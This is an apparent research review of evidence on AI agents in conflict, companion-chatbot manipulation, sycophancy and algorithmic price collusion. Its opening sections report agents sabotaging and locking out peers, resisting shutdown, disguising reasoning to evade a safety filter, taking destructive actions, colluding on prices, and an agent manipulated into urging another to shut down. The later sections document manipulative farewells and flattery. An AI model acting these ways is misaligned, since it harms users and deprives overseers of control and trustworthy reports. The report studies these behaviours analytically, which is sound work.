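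These numbers are invented, but Anthropic explains the worst behaviour in a similar way, saying that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. Anthropic bases this explanation on observing the episodes, and it reports no version in which it told the agents about each other from the start. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the sabotage came from the false inference and how much from the agents' determination to finish their tasks.

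A real incident suggests that agents can sabotage one another without being given incompatible instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes agents that were solving maths problems inside the company. A fault sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on how often they could use certain services. Many of the agents shut each other down and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, partly by using disguises and decoys.

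The maths problems didn't conflict, so sharing resources was enough to start a fight. The agents also misidentified their opponent. Some assumed that a safety filter was reacting to words in their written reasoning, so they decided to disguise their vocabulary. A conflict between agents can therefore lead them to try to evade human oversight, even when oversight has nothing to do with the problem. Anthropic's monitoring, which covers most of the company's internal use of the model, found only this one case, so such conflicts were very rare there.

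Agents can also do each other a lot of harm without hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that couldn't coordinate had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Each checked for an opening up to 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each agent tried to get ahead by asking more often, and nearly all of them got nothing, which is a very simple form of the race to the bottom. Someone who saw only the overloaded system might easily suspect sabotage.

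### What ended the fighting

The agents had no dedicated channel for messages, but they could leave them in the shared files and in the notes attached to code changes. In many of the episodes that ended well, an agent used these to say what it had been told to do. The others could then see that they were dealing with contradictory instructions rather than an enemy. The agents then removed their harmful code, apologised and asked a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity", and admitted that it had not.

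Asking a human was the best of these responses because the agents couldn't know which language the owner of the program wanted. Some Mythos 5 agents settled the question themselves by proposing a tournament in which each would write its version and the fastest program would win. The agent working in Rust expected to do well on speed, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", meaning choosing a test that favoured it. After Rust won, the other two agents accepted the result and gave up their tasks.

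The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that this outcome ignored two of the three users' instructions. A tournament is clearly better than sabotage, and only one language could win, but the users may not have cared about speed. They might have preferred a language their staff already knew, for example, and nobody asked them. The commentary recommends fixed rules outside the agents' control, such as limits on their access and a requirement to stop when instructions conflict.

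Communication doesn't always improve conduct. In Anthropic's pricing test, agents used a private channel to agree on minimum prices. How agents used the chance to talk depended on what they could gain from an agreement. In this test, the agreement would have hurt customers, who took no part in the conversation.

### Why abler models did not always behave better

The newer models ended their conflicts more often and faster, but Anthropic is cautious about concluding that ability improves conduct, mainly because the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before looking for a peaceful solution. A more capable agent is better at understanding why another agent interferes, but also better at winning the fight. If it acts before it understands the situation, its skill makes its first attack more effective.

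Mythos Preview's reasoning in one episode shows both abilities. It wrote that cutting off the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", so it had considered that they might not be enemies. It then weighed this harm against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. The argument is not absurd, but asking a human would have avoided both the harm and the fight.

The system card provides some independent support for Anthropic's caution. In broader tests, Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal somewhat more often than Opus 4.8, even though Mythos 5 is more capable. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs that in some of these cases it registered the action as a transgression while carrying it out, so better understanding would not have prevented those actions.

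Anthropic sees a conflict between training agents to overcome obstacles without supervision and wanting them to stop and ask when their instructions turn out to be ambiguous. An agent that has learned to overcome obstacles well may treat a colleague as one of them. Training that rewards only finished tasks would presumably strengthen this tendency and make agents less likely to stop and ask.

The claim that ability and good conduct are unrelated seems too strong for this evidence. The two models with the worst outcomes were older ones, and the most capable model almost always reached a truce. Newer models seem much better at ending conflicts but not reliably better at avoiding them.

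### Agents that people turned against each other

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a less controlled study, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran around the clock, had their own email accounts, and used chat servers alongside people and other agents. Four of them, including Ash and Flux, used Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6.

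A researcher instigated the clearest case of one agent acting against another. The researcher persuaded Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added special days with their own rules. The rules for "Agents' Security Test Day" required Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half of the time, but the researcher kept rewording the rules until it complied, and it sent another agent, Flux, a series of manipulative emails. Ash also shared the constitution with other agents without being asked.

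Ash had no grievance against Flux and nothing to gain from attacking it. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether agents become hostile by themselves, but it shows that an outsider can recruit one agent to attack another. A dishonest company could try the same thing on a competitor's agents, and the attack would appear to come from inside that competitor.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes experiments in which agents that shared a codebase carried planted ideas that encouraged their own spread, such as the supremacy of AI. Agents fairly often schemed against others, including in pairs where neither had started out with the idea. One agent called another's silence "formal non-compliance" and urged that it be isolated. As in the fight over the program, the agent mistook behaviour with an innocent explanation for opposition.

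*Agents of Chaos* also describes a milder case, in which an agent from outside the study falsely accused Ash of theft. A researcher had told Ash a made-up password and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash wiped its own email set-up in the attempt, then posted about this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The outside agent put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing and deleting the password without permission. In fact, the researcher had shared the password herself, and the email still existed. Shapira and colleagues don't report that the accusation led to anything worse, but a false accusation could matter much more in a market where other agents use such lists to decide whom to trade with.

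Doug and Mira cooperated well. When prompted to share what it had learned, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked through several failures without showing suspicion. Both used Opus 4.6, one of the two models that did worst in Anthropic's conflict experiment, but they knew about each other, had the same owner and had nothing to fight over. Although this is only one example, it suggests that agents' situation matters a lot to how they treat each other.

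### From colleagues to rival firms

Anthropic set up the conflict deliberately and gave the agents administrator rights, which let them lock each other out. The results therefore show how a conflict can develop, but not how often one would start in ordinary use. Agents from rival firms would rarely have such rights on each other's systems, so they would usually lack the most damaging options. They would still interact through marketplaces, advertising auctions and shared suppliers. In Andon Labs' vending simulations, for example, one agent used its control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

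The early steps of the escalation could easily occur between agents with separate owners. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) notes that people who work on the same large software project may have conflicting requirements and not know of each other. Their agents can make changes that are each valid but fail in combination. An agent could mistake the resulting fault for an attack, particularly if it knows that a competitor also uses the project.

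These ways of resolving the conflict would work less well between rival firms. When three agents work for one organisation, explaining the instructions solves most of the problem, because somebody has the authority to choose between them. Rival firms want different things, so if each firm's agent asked its own manager for help, both managers might tell it to carry on. Only a court, a regulator or the operator of a shared platform could settle the matter for both firms.

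Truces would also be harder to keep. Suppose two agents fight over a contract worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning, and the fight costs each of them 30, so fighting is worth 50 − 30 = 20 on average. A fair test that each expects to win half of the time is worth 50, so both should prefer the test. But the loser of the test gets nothing and could still expect 20 from resuming the fight. The agreement holds only if the penalty for breaking it, such as a fine or a lost reputation, is greater than 20. The Mythos 5 agents that lost their tournament gave up without any such penalty, but a firm probably would not want its agent to do that.

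An agent would also have to judge whether a rival's offer of a truce is sincere. Anthropic tested a related skill by having agents choose routes based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer agents may therefore be harder to fool with a false truce, but the sources in this test followed a script, and a capable rival would lie more cleverly.

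All three agents in each episode ran on the same model, which could have made agreement easier, because a proposal that seems fair to one copy probably seems fair to the others. However, when Anthropic had copies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same moment. Nobody has shown whether a mixture of models from different companies would fight more or less, so an obvious next step is to repeat the conflict experiment with such a mixture.

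A stable truce between rivals can harm their customers. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. This model nearly always reached an agreement in the conflict experiment, and it started every cartel in the June vending games. Skill at finding terms that everyone accepts is useful among colleagues, but it can also help competitors collude.

Developers can't solve the problem simply by training agents to get along. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson argues that training agents to cooperate may make them collude, while training them to compete may make them exploitative. As an example of collusion, he cites OpenAI agents that coordinated a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Some of the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. OpenAI believes that training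 agents to work under another agent's direction contributed to this deference to peers.

Anderson cites Anthropic's explanation that the lies and threats in the vending simulations came partly from training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, and most of the misconduct disappeared, but Opus 4.8 lost far more money to fraudulent wholesalers than its predecessor. Other changes between the two models may have contributed. Still, a firm that has to choose between an agent that bullies others and one that others can defraud has a clear commercial reason to prefer the first.

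## Evidence from chatbots built to keep people engaged

Most of the misconduct described so far took place in simulations with invented customers, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots whose makers earn more when users stay longer or come back more often. Critics of these products tend to claim that chatbots manipulate people, that the manipulation makes people use them more, and that competition between companies is the cause. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, an app's characters might plead with departing users only because the characters imitate clingy people in fiction, and the pleading might put users off.

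### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. They earn money mostly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they gain when people use them more. Some users say goodbye before they close the app, as they would to a person, which gives the chatbot a chance to hold them back. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, one of the oldest chatbots, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions.

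They then checked what six popular apps do with this chance. GPT-4o played the user, and after four exchanges of small talk the researchers had it send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of them judged whether the app's reply was manipulative, for instance because it made the user feel guilty or carried on as if nobody had said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app:

| App | Manipulative replies | Showed ads at the time |
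|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The combined rate for the first five apps is 37.4%. A simulated user sent the goodbyes, which the paper's abstract describes as real, but the replies came from products on the market. The results are strong evidence that several commercial apps use manipulative language, often within minutes of a user's first contact.

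It is less clear why the chatbots reply this way. On three of the apps, De Freitas and colleagues talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users create many of the characters on Character.AI, so a possessive reply may be what a character's creator wanted. The researchers leave open whether the replies come from the developers' instructions or from training for engagement, or are an unintended side effect.

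Flourish, a wellness app, gave no manipulative replies. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company committed to a social purpose as well as profit. This shows that a companion app can operate without these tactics, but one app is weak evidence that the business model makes the difference. Among the other five apps, the rate of manipulative replies didn't closely match how they made money. Chai, PolyBuzz and Talkie all showed ads and sold premium extras, yet PolyBuzz and Talkie had more than four times Chai's rate of manipulative replies.

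### How much longer people stay

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The software then prompted them to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using it.

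| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
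| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did. The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times in the number of messages, which is so large partly because people who got a neutral farewell sent hardly any. The most effective tactic added about 80 seconds and three or four messages.

By a rough calculation, the tactics have only a small effect on total use. If real users reacted like the participants, and the apps used each tactic as often as in the audit, the tactics would add about 15 seconds to the average goodbye in the five apps. Since only 12% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, that is two to four seconds per conversation. The true figure could be higher among people attached to their companion, since the participants had chatted with a new chatbot for only 15 minutes. It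 could be lower because the participants said goodbye when the software told them to and may not have needed to leave.

When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, people stayed out of curiosity. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, this tactic worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15. The other tactics worked partly by making people angry, which led them to write more but didn't explain the extra time they stayed. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed after either kind of tactic. Among people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% answered politely. One participant told the chatbot that had grabbed them, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". A company that measures engagement by counting messages would record all these replies as success.

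The hint kept people longest, and although participants recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, it made them no more inclined to leave the app or warn others about it. The possessive replies made people much more inclined to leave. Some participants in the experiment with Jessie complained about her on Reddit, using words like "clingy" and "possessive". Competition might therefore drive out crude tactics, since users who resent them can switch apps, but it gives companies little reason to drop tactics that users don't resent.

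These experiments are good evidence that manipulation prolongs a single conversation. They are much weaker evidence about use over months, which matters more to a company that sells subscriptions. No participant heard the same hook twice, and a user who stays for "one more thing" and hears something trivial may not stay the next time.

### How common flattery is

General-purpose assistants have a subtler way to please users, which is to approve of what they do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than the people did. The study used three collections of text:

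- For 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models' rate of approval was 48% higher than that of human advisers.
- In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The researchers had chosen posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
- For 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models' rate of approval was 47%.

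The figure for the Reddit posts probably overstates flattery somewhat. Every post had the same verdict, so any mistake by a model counts as siding with the user, even if the model only misread the story.

The 47% approval rate for harmful actions is based only on replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, these were about 1,430 of the 6,560 replies, so it clearly approved of the action in about one reply in ten. But helping someone without mentioning the problem can also amount to approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same title, report that models were still much more approving than people when replies were counted in other ways.

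The preprint's tests took place between March and August 2025, on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 that companies have since replaced. But the problem still exists in newer models. Conlon and Schwardmann found 102 models to be sycophantic, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. The evidence that chatbots flatter people is therefore strong. Whether this counts as manipulation depends partly on the definition, since many users may want encouragement and know that they are getting it.

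### What flattery does to people's judgement

In the most realistic of three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Half of them used a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified, and the rest used one instructed to treat it as unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people with the approving chatbot felt about one point more in the right than the others, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

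The effects were larger when participants read a single reply about an imagined dispute. There, neither a warmer tone nor being told that the reply came from a human rather than an AI made a difference to these judgements. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after an approving reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one.

The experiments compare an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. They include no balanced chatbot and no group without a chatbot, so any difference between the groups could arise because the approving chatbot made people more self-righteous or because the disapproving one made them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody knows who was in the wrong in the real conflicts, so it's also impossible to say who was misled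 about them.

Conlon and Schwardmann did include decisions made without AI, and their result looks much more reassuring. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot for some decisions, an extra sycophantic one for others, and no chatbot for the rest.

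About 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning. Yet the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without AI. With the extra sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments were supportive and nearly all of this convergence disappeared, but people still ended up no further apart than without AI. Of 249 researchers who predicted the effect of a sycophantic chatbot resembling ChatGPT, 82% had expected it to push people apart.

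This is probably because slanted advice still contains information. More than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments favoured the other option, and choices converged more when that share was higher. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people's answers more accurate.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, a more flattering chatbot left people closer to their initial positions. They differ on whether people would be better off with no chatbot. Only Conlon and Schwardmann tested this, and they used decisions that matter less to most people than a quarrel with a friend or relative. A chatbot could plausibly improve someone's investments and still harm their friendships. But a person who can't ask a chatbot about a quarrel might ask a close friend, who may take their side more readily than strangers on Reddit would. An experiment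 on real conflicts that included a group given no AI advice would help settle this.

### Whether people come back for flattery

Cheng and colleagues also found that people preferred the approving chatbot. Participants rated its answers about 9% better in the live conversations, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the extra sycophantic one.

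Both results make sense if people like about as much flattery as they already get. Suppose users rate their willingness to return at 4.7 out of 7 for a chatbot that condemns them, 5.3 for one as flattering as today's products, and 5.2 for one that flatters even more. Cheng and colleagues' approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial ones do, so they would find that people prefer flattery, while Conlon and Schwardmann would find that people don't want more of it.

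Neither study tested a kind but honest chatbot, which a well-meaning competitor would presumably offer. Competition would reward honesty if such a chatbot scored 5.5 and punish it if the chatbot scored 5.0. Cheng and colleagues' claim that developers have no incentive to reduce flattery depends on that score.

### The GPT-4o update from the inside

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update that unintentionally made the chatbot more flattering to its users. The company had trained the update partly on thumbs-up clicks. The rollout finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

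OpenAI explained that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm that a malicious user might do, and they did not flag pleasant conversations with ordinary users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to hold back a release, even when users like the model in tests.

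*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT on some of its users. According to four employees, people preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. This is the best evidence from a real product that flattery raises use. But besides being more flattering, HH differed from the older model in other ways, such as its handling of memory, so flattery may explain only part of the increase.

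OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal review. If the employees are right, people at OpenAI had recognised the flattery before the release, and good usage figures outweighed their concern.

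Users' complaints led OpenAI to correct the worst of the flattery within days, which is some evidence that customers can protect themselves when manipulation is blatant. But OpenAI only went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also seems to have considered too sycophantic, since he complained about "the last couple of" updates. The company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose the March version's progress in mathematics, science and coding. Customers who wanted that version's help with code therefore had to accept its flattery too.

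The harm seems to fall heavily on a small group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users (about 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though ChatGPT did not necessarily cause their condition. A test of whether most users like a new version could easily miss such a small group, just as average scores missed the harm to a few vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' training experiment.

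OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because lonely or unhappy people use chatbots more, but the finding still suggests that heavy use is a poor sign that a chatbot is serving its users well.

### How rivalry shaped later choices

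None of this shows that competition caused the flattery. A company without rivals would also want people to come back, because it would still have subscriptions to sell and investors to satisfy. Blaming competition would require evidence that pressure from rivals made a company pursue engagement more than it otherwise would have.

The closest thing to such evidence is a message that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent to staff in October 2025. In August, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold. In his message, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and said that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to four employees, he said that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including raising daily users by 5% by the end of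 the year.

In the same month, Altman said that ChatGPT could become more like a friend again because OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health risks. Fortune (2026) reports that in the models that followed, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the company took account of users who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is.

This sequence is consistent with rivalry pushing companies towards engagement, but it also has an innocent explanation. Warmth isn't the same as manipulation, and a company that competes by giving customers what they want would be expected to let them choose a friendlier tone. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone by itself didn't affect how people judged their conflicts. If rivalry had made chatbots steadily more flattering, Conlon and Schwardmann should also have found an increase since 2024, but they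 found none.

Competition also pushed OpenAI towards improvements that users presumably welcomed. In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, Newsday reported. The order postponed several other projects, including advertising, according to PPC Land, an online marketing trade publication.

The evidence that competition causes manipulation is much weaker than the evidence that manipulation exists. It comes mostly from internal messages at one company, OpenAI, as employees described them to reporters. These messages suggest that competition made user numbers more important within the company, but they don't show that anyone decided to manipulate users to reach a target.

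### Advertising in chatbots

The delay to advertising was short. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was starting to test ads in ChatGPT, two days after Google had said there were no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman (2026), *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Competition could discourage ads, because annoying users is riskier when a rival is ad-free, but it could also encourage them, because a company under pressure to offer a good free product needs some way to pay for it.

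The ad test covered ChatGPT's free version and its cheap Go subscription. Users can avoid the ads by paying for a more expensive plan, and free users can also turn them off if they accept fewer messages per day. OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and says it optimises those answers for what is most helpful to the user.

If OpenAI keeps this promise, advertisers can't buy a recommendation in an answer. A company that runs ads in its chatbot would still have a reason to prolong conversations, because longer ones leave more room for ads. OpenAI says in its advertising principles that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. This is compatible with the October 2025 target, since a company can aim for more daily users without trying to make each one stay longer. When asked about its aims that autumn, OpenAI spoke of "healthy engagement" and said it watches whether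 users return, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. De Freitas and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about such measures, as people may also stay out of curiosity, politeness or annoyance.

Outsiders can't easily verify a promise about how a company trains its models, but they could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the products it recommends. A difference would be strong evidence that the company broke its promise, but finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it kept it, because a company could train the same bias into the model that all its customers use.

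Keeping ads separate from answers is also harder for agents that buy things, such as Meta's Muse, because Meta plans to charge a fee on sales, which would make its income depend directly on what users buy.

### Lawsuits and laws

If users don't notice manipulation, or don't mind it, courts and regulators may be the only ones to penalise it. OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits by November 2025. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for weeks before he died. The company has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, the kind that a focus on engagement would encourage.

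Character.AI faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In October 2026 the company, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy, Futurism reported. The bankruptcy does not show that the market punishes manipulation, because Character.AI used manipulative replies less than half as often as PolyBuzz or Talkie in the audit. The lawsuits also concerned deaths rather than ordinary users who stayed too long, so a company's everyday tactics can apparently go unchallenged even when it is sued over its worst cases.

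Laws on companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and, in certain circumstances, to tell users that they are talking to an AI. An app could probably comply with both laws and still use emotional appeals to keep users from leaving.

More general consumer law might cover more of this behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the chatbots' replies to goodbyes fit the US Federal Trade Commission's description of "dark patterns", designs that subvert or impair people's autonomy. They also point to the European Union's AI Act, which restricts manipulative techniques. But the Act bans a technique only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A reply that delays someone by 80 seconds probably wouldn't meet that test unless regulators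 could show the cumulative effect of such delays over months of use.

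## Evidence from pricing software and trading agents in real markets

Most field evidence on AI sellers so far comes from older pricing software, which petrol stations, landlords and online shops have used for years. This software sets or recommends prices but doesn't exchange messages with anyone, so researchers can learn something about collusion from it but little about deception. There is much less evidence on language models that trade real goods.

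### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. These reports cover the period around 2017, when AI pricing software became widely available to the stations. One such program, from the Danish company a2i Systems, learned from past sales, rivals' prices and conditions such as the weather, then chose the price it predicted would be most profitable. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the reports to study how the software affected margins, meaning the difference between the pump price and the wholesale price after tax.

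No public list showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from each station's behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, describe four signs: how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each sign, the researchers found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

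Adopters might have had rising margins anyway, for example because they had better managers. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had, since a brand's decision shouldn't depend on conditions at one station. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%.

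In a working version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) report that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted pricing software. They take the delay as a sign that the programs gradually learned not to compete. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately.

A seller has little reason to cut its price if rivals quickly match the cut. In the earlier example, two shops with a unit cost of 10 share 100 buyers, and each earns 250 by charging 15. A shop that cuts its price to 14 earns 400 if its rival takes a day to notice. If the rival matches the cut within minutes, the shop earns only about 200, which is less than the 250 it would earn by staying at 15.

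### Other explanations for the higher margins

The working paper found no significant change in average margins at stations without local competitors, and their highest prices fell. If the gains elsewhere had come simply from better demand prediction, these stations should have gained too. Many two-station markets had only one apparent adopter, so it was probably uncommon for a station to look like an adopter only because it was reacting to a rival that had adopted.

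The data don't show which software each station used, so it is harder to rule out that both stations bought the same program and its supplier coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov therefore want competition authorities to conduct a census of pricing software.

One fast seller might also be enough to raise prices. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that a firm whose algorithm reacts quickly and sticks to its rule can push prices up even if its rival thinks only about the present. Similarly, the US Federal Trade Commission alleges in a 2023 lawsuit that Amazon used a secret algorithm to find products whose prices rivals tended to match, raised those prices, and kept them up once the rivals followed. Amazon rejects the allegations. The single-seller explanation fits the German data poorly, because margins didn't change where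 only one of two stations adopted pricing software.

The size of the German effect is less certain than its direction. A simple comparison of adopters with other stations, without the brand-based adjustment, showed almost no effect. In the working paper, only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets ended up with two adopters, and Assad and colleagues' estimate for these markets rose from 28% in one draft to 38% in another three months later. The data also end in December 2018. If both stations adopted in mid-2017 and margins took a year to rise, the data cover only about six months of higher margins.

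The study is still the best field evidence that pricing software can learn to collude tacitly. The year's delay before collusion may not apply to language models, because Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 sellers kept prices high without any special training.

### Later studies of petrol, online shopping and rent

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) has better data on adoption, including which software each Swedish petrol station used from 2021 to 2023. Only a handful used AI. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively high prices during the afternoon peak. This doesn't necessarily contradict the German result, because with so few AI stations, most presumably competed with stations that didn't use AI, and German stations in that position didn't raise market margins either.

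When sellers' software stops competing on Amazon, products can become cheaper because sellers spend less on advertising. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studies sellers that set prices and also bid for prominent places in search results. Suppose a product costs 10 to supply, advertising costs 3 per sale and the price is 15, which leaves a profit of 2. If every seller's software learns to bid less, advertising might cost only 1 per sale. The seller could then lower its price to 14 and increase its profit to 3.

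Data from nearly 2,400 product searches partly fit this explanation. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn’t Always Drive Prices Higher*, prices were lower where algorithms were widespread and shoppers considered few products. Prices were higher where shoppers compared many products, presumably because advertising matters less there and sellers save less by lowering their ad bids. The sellers' software may therefore be colluding in both cases, with opposite effects on buyers.

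Rent software raises a different problem, because one company may advise many competing landlords. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied US apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords with pricing software charged lower rents than similar landlords without it and filled more apartments. During the recovery, they charged more and had more vacancies. So at least part of the software's effect was to make rents follow the market more closely, which can lead to high rents in a boom without any coordination.

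Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by estimating how tenants choose apartments, then testing whether rents were better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by landlords with the same software maximising their combined profit. The second explanation fitted better, but they found no significant sign of coordination between landlords using different software.

Researchers estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average rent of 4.2 million apartments. That comes to about $1.3 billion a year, a little less than the $1.5 billion their paper gives. The estimate depends on how they modelled tenants' choices, and the data can't show how the coordination came about. Policy analysts at the Montgomery County Office of Legislative Oversight in Maryland called the evidence on rent algorithms "limited and somewhat mixed". Of the two working papers they found, only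 one had statistically significant evidence of coordination.

### Better agents get better prices

None of this software haggles, but in December 2025 Anthropic had language models haggle over its employees' real belongings, as its *Project Deal* (2026) describes. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then listed items, made offers and closed deals without asking the employees for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

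Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every employee had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know about this difference.

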